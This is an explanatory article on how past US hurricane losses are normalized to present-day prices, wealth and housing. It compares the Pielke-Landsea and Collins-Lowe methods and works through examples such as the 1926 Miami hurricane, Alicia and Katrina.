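# Normalizing historical catastrophe losses to present-day exposure

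## What it means to normalize a past disaster loss

Normalization estimates what a past disaster would cost if it struck the people, wealth and buildings in its path today. Researchers and insurers have used it most for hurricanes in the United States, where loss records go back to 1900.

The standard example is the Great Miami hurricane of September 1926, which made landfall at Miami Beach and again two days later near the border between Florida and Alabama. It did about $105 million of damage in 1926 dollars. Muller, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, estimate that the same hurricane would have cost $178 billion in 2022, about 1,700 times as much. They used the Collins-Lowe method, which scales the original damage by the rise in prices, in real wealth per housing unit and in the number of housing units in the affected counties.

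Inflation explains little of this increase. *Normalized Hurricane Damages in the United States* (Pielke and Landsea, 1998) gives a price increase of 11.75 times between 1938 and 1995, and Muller and colleagues give one of 2.48 times between 1983 and 2022. Multiplying the two gives about 29, which overstates inflation over the whole period because it counts 1983 to 1995 twice and because prices were higher in 1926 than in 1938. But even 29 times $105 million is only about $3 billion. Factors other than inflation must account for a further increase of nearly 60 times, at the very least.

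Most of the difference comes from Miami's growth. The city was barely thirty years old when the storm hit. Pielke and Landsea note that by 1990, two south Florida counties (Dade and Broward) held more people than all 109 coastal counties from Texas to Virginia had held in 1930. These people also own more than their grandparents did. A price index tracks the cost of the same goods over time, so it does not count the extra houses on the shore or the extra possessions inside them.

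It also doesn't account for where the growth happened. Collins and Lowe, in *A Macro Validation Dataset for U.S. Hurricane Models*, normalized the insured losses from Hurricane Camille in 1969 for two neighbouring Mississippi counties. Prices rose equally in both, but by 2000 the number of housing units had more than tripled in Hancock County and only about doubled in Harrison County. The insured loss therefore grows 27-fold in Hancock and 16-fold in Harrison.

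### One storm, one town, two dates

An imaginary town helps keep the terms distinct. In 1950 the town has 1,000 houses, each worth $10,000 including its contents. A hurricane destroys a tenth of the total value. In 2020 a hurricane with the same winds, surge and track hits the town again. By then, prices have risen tenfold, the town has grown to 3,000 houses, and the average inflation-adjusted value of a house and its contents has doubled.

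The *hazard* is the damaging physical event, described by its strength, size and location. In this example, it is the same on both dates. *Exposure* is the people, property or activity that a hazard could harm, here $10 million of property in 1950 and $600 million in 2020. *Vulnerability* is the share of exposed value lost at a given strength of hazard, which is one tenth for the 1950 houses.

The damage reported in 1950, in 1950 money, is the *base loss*: $1 million. Correcting it for prices alone gives an *inflation-adjusted loss* of $10 million. A *normalized loss* is the base loss scaled to the prices, wealth and population or housing of a chosen *reference year*. With 2020 as the reference year, the calculation is

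$1 million × 10 (prices) × 2 (real wealth per house) × 3 (houses) = $60 million.

A normalized loss has to be reported with its reference year. For a growing town, normalizing the loss from a 1950 storm to 2010 will usually give a smaller figure than normalizing it to a later year, even though the storm is the same.

All these amounts are *economic losses*, which cover all direct damage, such as wrecked buildings, but not later effects, such as the property tax that the town fails to collect in later years. The *insured loss* is the part that insurers pay. If they pay half, the normalized insured loss is $30 million. The insured share changes over time. Collins and Lowe assume that insurance covered about 16 percent of US hurricane damage in 1926 and 55 percent by 2000, so applying the old share to an old economic loss does not give a present-day insured loss.

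Now suppose the 2,000 newer houses are sturdier and lose a twentieth of their value in such a storm, while the old ones lose a tenth. The 2020 hurricane then does $40 million of damage. The normalized loss for 1950 is still $60 million, because the multiplication doesn't account for how sturdy the houses are. Someone comparing the two figures may wrongly conclude that the 2020 storm was weaker, when the two storms were identical. Pielke (2022) illustrates this error with a single beach house that gains a stronger neighbour.

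*Exceedance probability* is the chance that a loss above a stated amount occurs in a year, for example a 1 percent chance of losing more than $60 million. The *tail* of a loss distribution consists of the rare, very large losses. Two hurricanes in seventy years are far too few to estimate either one reliably for the town.

### The question a normalized loss answers

A normalized loss is an estimate of what a past disaster would cost if it happened in the reference year.

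A normalized loss does not measure how likely the event is. Collins and Lowe ranked each state's normalized losses for 1900 to 1999 and listed the worst year as the "100-year" loss. South Carolina's, from Hurricane Hugo in 1989, is about ten times Georgia's, from Hurricane Opal in 1995. The two states are neighbors on the same coast, so their true risk is unlikely to differ that much. Georgia had no hurricane landfall in the twentieth century, after several major ones in the nineteenth. Collins and Lowe warn against confusing their ranking with the long-term probabilities that a model would give.

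A normalized loss can differ from what the event would cost after buildings or defences have changed. The $178 billion for Miami is calculated as if every home standing in 2022 were as weak as the homes of 1926. Muller and colleagues themselves call this assumption problematic because Florida's building codes have become so strict. For that reason alone, a repeat of the storm should cost less than the normalized figure.

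### Three uses, and the errors each can bear

Insurers need normalized losses because their own loss records are too short to contain the worst events. According to Collins and Lowe, property insurers typically set prices from three to six years of recent losses, and the actuarial literature before 1992 suggested using thirty years for wind damage. Thirty years can easily pass without a severe hurricane in a given place.

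A normalized record covering several decades gives at least a rough estimate of how often large losses occur. Normalized losses exceeded $10 billion in 13 of the 71 years from 1925 to 1995, from which Pielke and Landsea inferred a chance of at least one in six each year. The record can also be used to check *catastrophe models*, the software that estimates losses by combining simulated or historical hazards with exposure and vulnerability data. These models can be badly wrong. Pielke and Landsea recall that before Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, loss experts had relied on them to put the worst case for the US coast at around $10 billion. The director of the National Hurricane Center had told a congressional committee that a repeat of the 1926 storm might cause up to $35 billion in damage, and that many people thought this too high. Andrew then cost about $30 billion in south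 Florida alone. *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* argues for checking the models this way because their long-term predictions influence major financial decisions and, at the time of writing, nobody had tested them against a transparent baseline.

Climate researchers also use normalized losses to test for a trend in the hazard itself. If coastal growth alone explained the rise in losses, normalized losses should show no trend. A 1995 US Senate report claimed that hurricanes were becoming more frequent and more severe, and inflation-adjusted losses seemed to support this. The increase disappeared when Pielke and Landsea normalized the record, a result that later studies have both reproduced and disputed. Pielke has since argued that researchers shouldn't look for a climate signal in economic data at all, and should instead use storm records to check whether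 the normalization worked.

News coverage of the hurricane's centenary in September 2026 gave the public several normalized or modelled figures. Claims Journal's *100 Years After Miami Hurricane, Similar Storm Would Top $200B in Losses* (2026) reported an estimate from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. CBS News' *How the Great Miami Hurricane of 1926 devastated South Florida* (2026) said a similar storm would cost as much as $235 billion "today" but gave no reference year. Both articles correctly present the figure as the cost of a similar storm now. Diario Las Américas' *100 Years Ago, a Massive Hurricane Hit Miami* (2026) instead described the original $105 million as "equivalent to more than $164 billion today". Most readers will take this as a conversion of old dollars into new ones, which would make it too high by a factor of more than 50.

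The difference between $178 billion and $235 billion hardly matters to a newspaper reader, since either figure shows that Miami has a great deal to lose, but it is important to an insurer deciding how much capital to hold against a Miami hurricane. Gaps this large arise easily because the multiplier for an old storm magnifies any error in the base loss. For example, CBS News rounds the 1926 damage from $105 million to $100 million, and that $5 million difference becomes about $8.5 billion in 2022.

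A researcher looking for a trend can tolerate such errors if they are random. *Normalized Hurricane Damages in the United States* (Pielke, Gratz and colleagues, 2006) cites work on large floods in which independent damage estimates for the same event differed by as much as 40 percent, but the errors showed no systematic bias over time. Even a record that understates every storm by a third has the same trend in percentage terms, though an insurer relying on it would underestimate every loss by a third.

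A small error that compounds with the age of the storm ruins a trend test. If the adjustment overstates growth by 1 percent a year, a 2012 storm normalized to 2022 comes out about 10 percent too high, but the 1926 storm comes out 2.6 times too high. This makes the early decades look worse than they were and could hide a real increase in the hazard. Ignoring the fact that houses have become sturdier has the same effect. Changes in how agencies count damage can also bias the trend in either direction, so Muller and colleagues publish figures for individual storms but decline to fit trend lines to them.

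Pielke, Gratz and colleagues count 32 storms before 1940 that made landfall with no reported damage, against 8 since. Pielke and Landsea had looked at 16 such storms from 1925 onward, most of them weak and on thinly settled coasts, and judged that including them would barely change the totals. These gaps in the record therefore have little effect on an estimate of the tail, but they would make a count of damaging storms per decade show an increase that came partly from better reporting.

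### Where the method came from

In 1993, Christopher Landsea, a meteorologist at the US government's Hurricane Research Division, published hurricane losses adjusted for inflation and coastal population but not wealth. In 1998, he and Roger Pielke Jr., who studied the effects of weather on society, added wealth and kept the procedure simple enough for anyone to repeat. Their *Pielke-Landsea method* adjusts losses for inflation, real wealth per person and the population of the affected counties. Andrew, until then the costliest hurricane on record, fell to second place at $33 billion, behind the 1926 storm at $72 billion (both with 1995 as the reference year). The Atlantic Oceanographic and Meteorological Laboratory, a federal research centre, puts total damage from US hurricanes between 1925 and 1995 at $61 billion unadjusted and $340 billion normalized.

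Douglas Collins and Stephen Lowe published their dataset in 2001, when some insurance regulators were rejecting catastrophe models because outsiders could not verify them. They wanted a historical record that a lay person could compare with a model's results. They replaced population with housing units because the census counts people at their main residence and so misses vacation homes, which are common on the hurricane coast. They used insured losses because insurers were the main users of the models. For the 1926 storm, they started from $105 million of economic loss, treated $16.5 million of it as insured, and arrived at a normalized insured loss of $49.7 billion for 2000.

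The Collins-Lowe method used today is a modified version of the original. When Pielke, Gratz, Collins and colleagues compared the two methods, they applied the housing-unit adjustment to economic losses so that the results would be comparable. They also dropped a step in which Collins and Lowe had used a hurricane model to divide each loss among counties. The $178 billion figure for 2022 comes from the modified version, so it is an economic loss and is consistent with the much smaller insured loss that Collins and Lowe published for the same storm.

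## The standard formulas: inflation, wealth, and population or housing

Both standard methods multiply the base loss by three growth ratios. Each ratio divides a figure for the reference year by the same figure for the year of the storm, so a ratio of 2 means that the quantity doubled. The Pielke-Landsea method is

*L* = *D* × *I* × *W* × *P*

and the Collins-Lowe method, in the modified version that researchers now use, is

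*L* = *D* × *I* × *V* × *H*

where

- *L* is the normalized loss, in the money of the reference year
- *D* is the base loss, in the money of the storm's year
- *I* is the growth in prices
- *W* is the growth in real (inflation-adjusted) wealth per person
- *P* is the growth in the population of the affected counties
- *V* is the growth in real wealth per housing unit
- *H* is the growth in the number of housing units in the affected counties.

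*I*, *W* and *V* are national figures. *P* and *H* cover only the affected counties, which studies have chosen in different ways. Multiplying these factors assumes that losses rise in proportion to wealth and population. *High-income does not protect against hurricane losses* disputes this assumption for the United States.

### Where the inputs come from

The price ratio *I* comes from the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the economy produces, not only what households buy. The official US series starts in 1929. For earlier years, Pielke, Gratz and colleagues used unofficial estimates recommended by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes the deflator.

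The same agency publishes the wealth figures as the "current-cost net stock of fixed assets and consumer durable goods". This is roughly the cost, at a given year's prices, of replacing all the buildings, equipment, vehicles and lasting household goods in the country, less depreciation. It leaves out land, which is reasonable because hurricanes rarely destroy land. It includes some items that matter little for hurricane losses, such as highways and military facilities, but Collins and Lowe found that these made up less than 10 percent of the closely related series they used in 1995.

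Researchers calculate *W* by dividing the growth of this national stock by *I* and by the growth of the US population. To calculate *V*, they use the growth in the number of US housing units instead of population growth.

*Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* explains that Pielke and Landsea started their record in 1925 because the wealth series begins that year. To go back to 1900, Muller and colleagues assume that national wealth grew by 3 percent a year from 1900 to 1924. They chose this rate, the average for 1925 to 1928, over the 6 percent average for 1925 to 2005.

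Pielke, Gratz and colleagues warn in their 2006 draft that changing this assumption has a large effect on losses before 1925. The Great Miami hurricane of 1926 is just late enough to be unaffected. For the Galveston hurricane of 1900, they used 4 percent and got $99.4 billion, with 2005 as the reference year. The same calculation gives about $78 billion at 3 percent and about $160 billion at 6 percent.

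Muller and colleagues call 3 percent conservative because real GDP grew at about that rate in those years and wealth usually grows faster than GDP. It is probably more conservative than they suggest. The 6 percent average fits the wealth series before correction for inflation. Between 1979 and 2005, wealth grew by 6.0 percent a year in current dollars but only 2.7 percent in real terms. The 3 percent therefore also appears to be growth in current dollars, while the GDP growth used to justify it is real. Prices rose a lot between 1900 and 1924, mostly around the First World War, so 3 percent growth in current dollars would mean little or no real growth in wealth. Collins and Lowe originally assumed 2.5 percent real growth and 3.5 percent inflation for the same years, or about 6 percent together. If their assumption is closer to the truth, the newer figures for storms before 1925 are much too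 low.

County population comes from the census, taken every ten years, so researchers estimate the population in the year of a storm by assuming it changed by the same number of people each year between censuses. This works well for a county that grows slowly and less well for one that grows quickly. If a county grew from 40,000 to 140,000 people in a decade, this method would put its population at 100,000 after six years, but growth at a constant percentage rate would put it at only about 85,000. Using 85,000 would raise the normalized loss by 18 percent.

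Housing counts are less reliable for the early decades. Collins and Lowe had county figures only from 1940 onward and estimated earlier ones from population. Pielke, Gratz and colleagues did much the same and advised readers to treat housing-based losses before 1940 as more uncertain. Muller and colleagues entered county figures by hand from old census reports.

### Hurricane Alicia, worked in full

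Hurricane Alicia struck Texas in August 1983 and did $3 billion of damage there. Muller and colleagues use it as their worked example, with 2022 as the reference year.

Between 1983 and 2022, US prices rose by a factor of 2.48, while national wealth in current dollars rose from $12.6 trillion to $93.6 trillion, a factor of 7.40. Real wealth therefore grew by a factor of 2.98 (7.40 / 2.48). The population grew from 233 million to 336 million, a factor of 1.44, so real wealth per person grew by a factor of 2.07 (2.98 / 1.44).

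Under the rule that Muller and colleagues use, the affected counties are Brazoria and Galveston. Their combined population grew by a factor of 1.87, from 397,467 to 745,298.

For the housing version, US housing units rose from 92.5 million to 145.3 million, a factor of 1.57, so real wealth per housing unit rose by a factor of 1.89. Housing units in the two counties rose from 152,530 to 312,696, a factor of 2.05.

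| | Pielke-Landsea | Collins-Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Base loss (1983) | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Growth in prices | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Growth in real wealth, per person or per housing unit | 2.07 | 1.89 |
| Growth in county population or housing units | 1.87 | 2.05 |
| Normalized loss (2022) | $28.8 billion | $28.8 billion |

Muller and colleagues round the housing result to $29 billion. Elsewhere in the paper, they print slightly different factors for the same storm: 2.48 × 1.87 × 1.97 for the population version, with a total of $28.9 billion, and 2.49 × 1.71 × 2.05 for the housing version, with a total of $29 billion. Applied to the original loss, these factors give $27.4 billion and $26.2 billion. The totals are probably right and these factors wrong, because the factors in the table match the paper's wealth, population and housing figures. The table's factors are therefore the better ones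 for reproducing the calculation.

### Inflation cancels out

The price ratio appears in the formula twice. It multiplies the base loss directly, and it is also hidden inside *W*, where it divides. Write *G* for the growth of national wealth in current dollars and *N* for the growth of the national population. Then *W* = *G* / (*I* × *N*), and

*L* = *D* × *I* × *G* / (*I* × *N*) × *P* = *D* × *G* × (*P* / *N*)

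The normalized loss is the base loss (*D*) times the growth of national wealth in current dollars (*G*) times the growth of the county relative to the country. The same steps give the housing version, *L* = *D* × *G* × (*H* / *M*), where *H* and *M* are the growth in the number of housing units in the county and in the US.

For Alicia, $3 billion × 7.40 × 1.87 / 1.44 comes to $28.8 billion, the same as before, without any price index.

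The choice of price index does not affect the result, as long as the inflation and real-wealth factors use the same index. With an index that shows prices tripling between 1983 and 2022, the growth factor for real wealth per person falls from 2.07 to 1.71, but the normalized loss is still $28.8 billion. The index only determines how much of the growth in nominal wealth per person counts as inflation and how much as real growth. For the same reason, using unofficial price estimates for the years before 1929 does not affect the result.

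Using a construction-cost index instead of a general one would make no difference either, if it replaced the deflator in both places. Building costs are already in *G*, because the wealth series values each building at what it would cost to replace that year. When building costs rise faster than other prices, the difference raises the "real wealth" ratio. The 2.07 for Alicia therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Americans owned twice as many things, since part of it may be that houses became more expensive to build relative to other goods. Adding a separate multiplier for construction costs to the standard formula would count some of that increase twice.

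Muller and colleagues report higher figures than an earlier normalization to 2017, and they attribute part of the rise to the high inflation of the following years. Inflation did raise the dollar value of the national stock, but using a different measure of inflation would have given exactly the same normalized losses.

The cancellation does not occur in the original Collins-Lowe calculation of 2001. Collins and Lowe used a wealth series that the government had already corrected for inflation with its own price data, then separately multiplied by the general price index. That index is not divided out again, so any error in it carries into the result. Their index started in 1950, and they assumed inflation of 3.5 percent for every earlier year.

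For a storm in 1926, that means 24 years of inflation at an assumed 3.5 percent. Prices fell sharply in the early 1930s, so the true average was probably well below that. If it was 2 percent, the assumption overstates the normalized loss by 42 percent, and Collins and Lowe's figure of $49.7 billion in insured losses for the Miami hurricane should have been about $35 billion. The modified version avoids this problem.

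### When population and housing give different answers

The two simplified formulas differ only in how they measure the county's growth relative to the country's, using *P* / *N* for people and *H* / *M* for housing units. The housing version therefore gives the higher figure only where the county's share of national housing grew faster than its share of national population. Muller and colleagues say roughly that it does so wherever housing grew faster than population, but Alicia is a counterexample. The two methods agree for that storm, although housing in the two Texas counties grew by 105 percent and population by only 88 percent.

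The population and housing versions give similar losses here because the number of people per housing unit fell by between 8 and 9 percent both in the two counties (from 2.61 to 2.38) and nationally (from 2.52 to 2.31). They give different losses only when people per housing unit changes at a different rate in the county than in the country. If it falls faster in the county, the housing version gives the higher loss.

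The choice between population and housing affects the normalized loss for Hurricane Frederic, which hit Alabama and Mississippi in 1979. Pielke, Gratz and colleagues normalized the loss to 2005. By then, the population of the three affected counties had grown by 29 percent, more slowly than the country's 33 percent, but their housing had grown by 55 percent, faster than the country's 42 percent. The normalized loss is $10.3 billion with population and $11.5 billion with housing.

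The gap is much larger for some older storms. For Hurricane Donna, which crossed the Florida Keys and the southwest coast of Florida in 1960, Muller and colleagues get $93 billion using housing and about $70 billion using population. Vacation homes, which a population count misses, are a likely reason. The relative gap can be even wider on thinly settled coasts. Pielke, Gratz and colleagues put a 1936 North Carolina hurricane at $0.6 billion using population and $1.3 billion using housing, although the housing figure relies on an estimate for the years before 1940.

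For the Miami hurricane of 1926, by contrast, Muller and colleagues get a higher loss with population ($207 billion) than with housing ($178 billion), because Miami's population has grown faster than its housing since then. The population method also gives the higher figure for the Galveston hurricane of 1915 ($158 billion against $138 billion) and the Lake Okeechobee hurricane of 1928 ($147 billion against $129 billion).

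Housing units are closer than population to what a hurricane damages, which is a good reason to prefer them for a coast full of holiday homes. The case is weaker for Miami. The housing method counts a studio apartment the same as a mansion, and neither method counts shops, offices or hotels. Collins and Lowe warn that their figures will be off in counties where commercial property grew at a different rate from housing. A city with more people per home probably has more schools, shops and workplaces per home, and population may capture these better. It seems safer to treat $178 billion and $207 billion as two reasonable estimates than to pick one.

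Pielke, Gratz and colleagues adjusted losses from 1900 to 2005 using both population and housing. The two totals differ by only about 2 percent, because the storms for which housing gives higher losses roughly offset those for which population does. The differences may not offset each other for an insurer with all its business in southwest Florida.

### Did local wealth grow at the national rate?

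The formula can also be viewed as dividing each base loss by the estimated total wealth of the affected counties, as *Modeling for Seasonal Marked Point Processes* (Xiao, Kottas and Sansó, 2015) does. That estimate is national wealth per person multiplied by the counties' population, so the main assumption is that wealth per person in those counties equals the national average.

The Pielke-Landsea method amounts to assuming that a storm would destroy the same share of the affected counties' estimated wealth today as it did when it struck. In 1983, the year of Alicia, national wealth was about $54,000 per person in that year's dollars. At that rate, the 397,467 people of Brazoria and Galveston counties owned about $21.5 billion, and the storm's $3 billion of damage was 14 percent of that. This share is high, probably because some of the damage fell outside the two counties. The same estimate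 of local wealth for 2022 is $208 billion, and 14 percent of that is $29 billion, which matches the normalized loss apart from rounding.

That estimate applies the national average to every county, which causes errors for counties that grew richer or poorer relative to the country after the storm. A county that has always been twice as rich as the rest of the country causes no error, because its extra wealth is already in the base loss.

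Suppose that real wealth per person in Brazoria and Galveston had grown 2.5 times between 1983 and 2022, and not 2.07 times as in the country as a whole. The normalized loss should then be

$3 billion × 2.48 × 2.5 × 1.87 = $34.8 billion

and the standard figure of $28.8 billion is 17 percent too low. If the two counties had fallen behind, with growth of only 1.6 times, the normalized loss should be $22.3 billion, and the standard figure is 29 percent too high.

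Both cases are plausible. Growth by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.07 over 39 years requires an annual growth rate only about half a percentage point higher. If that difference lasted for the 96 years from 1926 to 2022, the correct loss would be about 60 percent higher than the formula's.

The housing version has a similar weakness. It captures local growth in the number of houses, but not in their size or quality. If villas replace the same number of beach cottages, *H* stays at 1, and *V* rises only as fast as the national average.

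If some coastal counties became richer relative to the country and others poorer, without any pattern, the errors would partly cancel in a national total, although each storm's figure could still be far from correct. The problem would be worse if the hurricane coast as a whole had become relatively richer, for instance because wealthy people moved to the waterfront, since the method would then understate old storms more than recent ones and create a false upward trend. If the coast had become relatively poorer, the method would create a false downward trend.

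The obvious remedy is to use the affected region's own wealth, but the data are hard to find. Xiao and colleagues point out that others have divided each loss by the region's total wealth to get a ratio of actual to potential loss. Normalizing losses back to 1900 this way would require a wealth figure for each affected county in the year of each storm, but the stock of fixed assets in the standard formulas is a single national total that starts in 1925.

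## Reported damage and affected area: why estimates for one storm differ

Hurricane Katrina is the costliest storm in the record that Muller and colleagues compiled, at $234 billion with 2022 as the reference year. Adjusting for population instead of housing lowers this to $226 billion, a difference of less than 4 percent. The choice of base loss matters far more. Muller and colleagues start from $125 billion of damage in 2005, while the previous update of both methods, in 2018, started from $82.2 billion. With that lower base loss, the newer calculation gives $154 billion for Katrina, well below the $178 billion for the Miami hurricane of 1926.

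The standard formulas use a base loss and a list of affected counties as inputs. Both depend on judgment, and either can change the result more than the choice between population and housing does.

### Two base losses for the same storm

The 2018 update put Katrina's normalized loss at $119 billion, about half the newer figure. The higher base loss accounts for a factor of 1.5, and four more years of growth in prices and national wealth account for the remaining 1.3. Local growth contributed nothing, because the affected counties have fewer people and houses than they had in 2005.

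The 2018 update also used low base losses for two other recent storms. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, compare them with the National Hurricane Center's estimates:

| Storm | Base loss in the 2018 update | Hurricane Center's best estimate | Hurricane Center's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina (2005) | $82 billion | $125 billion | $97.4–145.5 billion |
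| Harvey (2017) | $60 billion | $125 billion | $90–160 billion |
| Irma (2017) | $35 billion | $50 billion | $37.5–62.5 billion |

All three of the lower figures fall below the bottom of the official range.

Vessey, Baker and colleagues, in *Combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability data to predict historical United States hurricane*, collected unadjusted losses from five datasets, including the two discussed here, and scaled them all to 2024 in the same way, so any remaining spread must come from the base losses. Their estimates are $190–290 billion for Katrina and $90–190 billion for Harvey. The top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom for Katrina and 2.1 times for Harvey, almost exactly the ratios between the Hurricane Center's best estimates and the base losses in the 2018 update. The spread therefore seems to come from two different ways of counting damage, with little random error.

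Pielke says the Hurricane Center's older method was a rule of thumb that doubled the losses reported by private insurers. The $82 billion estimate for Katrina appears to come from this rule, since the usual figure for private insured losses is about $41 billion. The rule works badly for floods because ordinary home insurance in the United States covers wind but excludes flooding, which homeowners insure mainly through a federal program, if at all. Doubling the private loss therefore tends to understate losses from storms that did much of their damage by water, such as Katrina and Harvey.

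The newer figures come from the National Centers for Environmental Information (NCEI), the federal archive for weather and climate data, which also uses claims from the flood insurance program. They are probably the better measure of what Katrina cost, but they are harder to defend for comparing Katrina with a storm of 1926, because nobody can estimate the older storm's damage in the same way. Pielke rejects the federal figures for this purpose and *Reply to Pielke (2025)* defends them, a dispute that matters most for estimating trends.

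### What the older reports count

For storms before 1980, Muller and colleagues consulted the original accounts, mostly in *Monthly Weather Review*, a meteorological journal that described each season's storms. The journal's damage figures combine losses from the Red Cross, a federal emergency office, insurance companies and newspapers, in proportions that vary by storm. Many totals include water damage, but it is hard to tell how the reports handled it. For several storms, Muller and colleagues replaced the journal's figure because it was incomplete.

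An old base loss may also cover only part of the area the storm damaged. If the counties used to measure growth don't match the area the base loss covers, the calculation applies one place's growth to another place's losses.

### Choosing the counties by the radius of maximum wind

The radius of maximum wind is the distance from a hurricane's centre to its strongest winds. Muller and colleagues draw a circle with this radius around the point of landfall and select the coastal counties it touches. Hurricane Alicia's radius was 10 nautical miles (about 19 kilometres), so the circle touched only two counties.

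Anyone with the storm data can repeat this method. Its main weakness is that damaging winds extend beyond the area of the strongest winds, especially in a powerful hurricane. Muller and colleagues considered multiplying the radius by 1.5 or 2 but used the radius itself because any multiple would be arbitrary. Vessey and colleagues use a much larger area, counting housing wherever winds reached 34 knots (39 miles per hour).

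The change of rule greatly affected the loss estimate for the Lake Okeechobee hurricane of 1928. The 2018 update estimated $51 billion using housing, while Muller and colleagues estimated $129 billion. Growth between the two reference years explains only a small part of the difference. The storm's radius of 30 nautical miles includes Palm Beach, Martin and Broward counties, which have grown greatly since 1928. Using this area seems reasonable because the original report placed the $25 million of damage mainly around Palm Beach and West Palm Beach, although most deaths occurred inland.

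Scaling damage by population change in the landfall counties fails for storms whose damage comes from rain. Harvey made landfall on a sparsely populated part of the Texas coast and then flooded Houston. The landfall counties have lost people since 2017, so the calculation scales Houston's flood damage by their population decline. The 2018 update avoided this by using statewide growth for storms it classed as rain events. Muller and colleagues chose not to do this because deciding which storms qualify takes judgment. The error for Harvey is still small because five years of growth make little difference, but the same error could be serious for a rain storm of the 1950s.

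They make exceptions where the damage reports list losses by state. Sandy made landfall in New Jersey in 2012, but about half of its losses were in New York, so they scale those losses by the growth of the whole state of New York.

### The Galveston hurricane of 1900

The county list matters most for the hurricane that destroyed Galveston, Texas, in September 1900. The *ICAT series*, a list of US hurricane losses that the insurer ICAT once published online, gives a normalized loss of $172 billion for a reference year of 2018. Muller and colleagues give $53 billion using housing and $58 billion using population, both for 2022. The $58 billion figure is the fairer comparison because the ICAT series also uses population. Its later reference year should have made it higher than the ICAT figure.

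It is so much lower because of Harris County, which contains Houston. Willoughby and colleagues explain that the ICAT series scales the damage by the population of Galveston and Harris counties. Between 1900 and 2010, Harris County grew 64-fold from about 64,000 people, and Galveston County grew 6.6-fold from about 44,000. Their combined population grew about 40-fold.

Muller and colleagues use a radius of 15 nautical miles, which includes Galveston and Brazoria counties but excludes Harris. Those two counties grew only about 13-fold between 1900 and 2022. The ratio of 40 to 13 is about 3, as is the ratio of $172 billion to $58 billion, so the choice of counties is enough to explain roughly the whole gap.

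The original damage report supports using the smaller area, because its estimate covered only Galveston Island. The report noted other damage inland that nobody had quantified. Including Harris County therefore multiplies the island's losses by the growth of Houston. Even the smaller area may be too large for this base loss, because the city of Galveston, where the destruction was worst, grew by only 26 percent between 1900 and 2010. Scaling by the city's growth would reduce the $58 billion to around $6 billion.

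None of these figures is a good estimate of what the storm would cost today, even ignoring the seawall the city has since built. The $6 billion figure excludes the mainland. The $172 billion figure includes Houston's growth but assumes Houston would lose the same share of its wealth as an island the sea had swept over. A sound estimate would need a dollar value for the mainland damage in 1900, which the report did not give.

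### Published figures for the Miami hurricane

The Miami hurricane of 1926 has a firmer base loss, and most studies start from the same $105 million, but their results still differ. In *Making sense of trends in disaster*, Pielke extends the 2018 update to 2022 and gets more than $260 billion. Muller and colleagues, using population, get $207 billion for the same year. The table lists these and earlier figures, all of which are economic losses.

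| Source | Method | Reference year | Normalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pielke and Landsea | Pielke-Landsea | 1995 | $72 billion |
| 2008 update | Pielke-Landsea | 2005 | $157 billion |
| 2018 update | Pielke-Landsea | 2018 | $236 billion |
| 2018 update | Collins-Lowe | 2018 | $208 billion |
| ICAT series | Pielke-Landsea | 2018 | $243 billion |
| Muller and colleagues | Pielke-Landsea | 2022 | $207 billion |
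| Muller and colleagues | Collins-Lowe | 2022 | $178 billion |
| Pielke | Probably Pielke-Landsea | 2022 | Over $260 billion |

The later reference years explain much of the rise from $72 billion to $236 billion, but not why the figures from Muller and colleagues are lower than those for 2018. Four years of growth in prices and national wealth raised Katrina's figure by a factor of 1.3, and the same factor would raise Miami's 2018 housing figure from $208 billion to about $270 billion.

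Muller and colleagues suggest that the county list explains the difference. The storm's radius of 20 nautical miles reaches only Miami-Dade County, so they leave out Broward County to the north, which has grown faster since 1926. If that is the whole explanation, leaving out Broward lowered the result by about a third, while switching from population to housing lowers it by only 14 percent. Leaving out Broward may also be a mistake, because the hurricane did heavy damage in Hollywood and Fort Lauderdale, both in that county. If the $105 million includes that damage, the calculation should include Broward's growth.

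The two figures for 2022 probably differ for more reasons than the county list. Pielke's is only about 10 percent above the 2018 figure, so he appears to allow for much less growth over those four years than Muller and colleagues do.

### Comparing storms with similar tracks

Comparing two storms that took similar paths gives a rough check on a normalization. If the normalization is sound, the storms' strength, size and exact landfall locations should plausibly explain the difference between their normalized losses.

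Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in 1992 with winds of 145 knots, compared with 125 knots for the 1926 Miami hurricane. Yet Muller and colleagues estimate normalized losses of $121 billion for Andrew's first landfall and $154 billion for the 1926 storm's ($125 billion and $178 billion with later landfalls). They attribute the difference to the 1926 storm's size and position, since its radius of maximum wind was twice Andrew's and its strongest winds reached downtown Miami, which Andrew's missed.

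A storm's losses depend heavily on where it comes ashore. In a 1992 newspaper analysis cited by Willoughby and colleagues, moving Andrew's damage pattern about 30 kilometres north, to where the 1926 hurricane came ashore, raised the loss from $20 billion to $62 billion. A weaker but wider storm that hit the city centre could therefore easily cost more than Andrew did.

Scaling the $62 billion from 1992 to 2018 by the growth of GDP gives just under $200 billion, since GDP grew from about $6.5 trillion to about $20.6 trillion. Willoughby and colleagues get $315 billion because they apply their average growth rate for 1900 to 2022, 6.45 percent, to those 26 years. They conclude that the $243 billion in the ICAT series is reasonable or possibly too low. It still looks reasonable for a storm twice as wide as Andrew, but scaling by actual GDP growth gives no reason to think it too low.

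Charley in 2004 and Ian in 2022 both struck southwest Florida as category 4 hurricanes. Muller and colleagues estimate Charley's damage at $49 billion and Ian's at $113 billion. Ian struck in the reference year, so its figure is the reported damage, and errors in the growth factors can affect only Charley's. The gap is plausible because Ian's radius was 20 nautical miles and Charley's was 5, so Ian's strongest winds reached crowded parts of Lee County that Charley's had missed. Ian also raised the sea by 10 to 15 feet or more at Fort Myers Beach, while Charley raised it by 6 to 7 feet. Stronger houses built after Charley probably reduced Ian's losses in neighbouring Charlotte County, so the gap might otherwise have been wider.

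Comparing similar storms can expose a gross error in a loss estimate but not a moderate one, because differences in size or strength can explain a wide range of gaps. Muller and colleagues attribute Donna's higher loss ($93 billion for the 1960 storm, compared with $75 billion for Irma in 2017) to its greater size. Ida in 2021 was smaller than Betsy in 1965, but its Louisiana landfall has the higher loss ($83 billion, compared with $62 billion for Betsy's), which Ida's greater strength could explain. With the 2018 update's base loss, Irma's loss would be about $52 billion and Donna's would be 77 percent higher instead of 24 percent, a gap that Donna's size could also explain.

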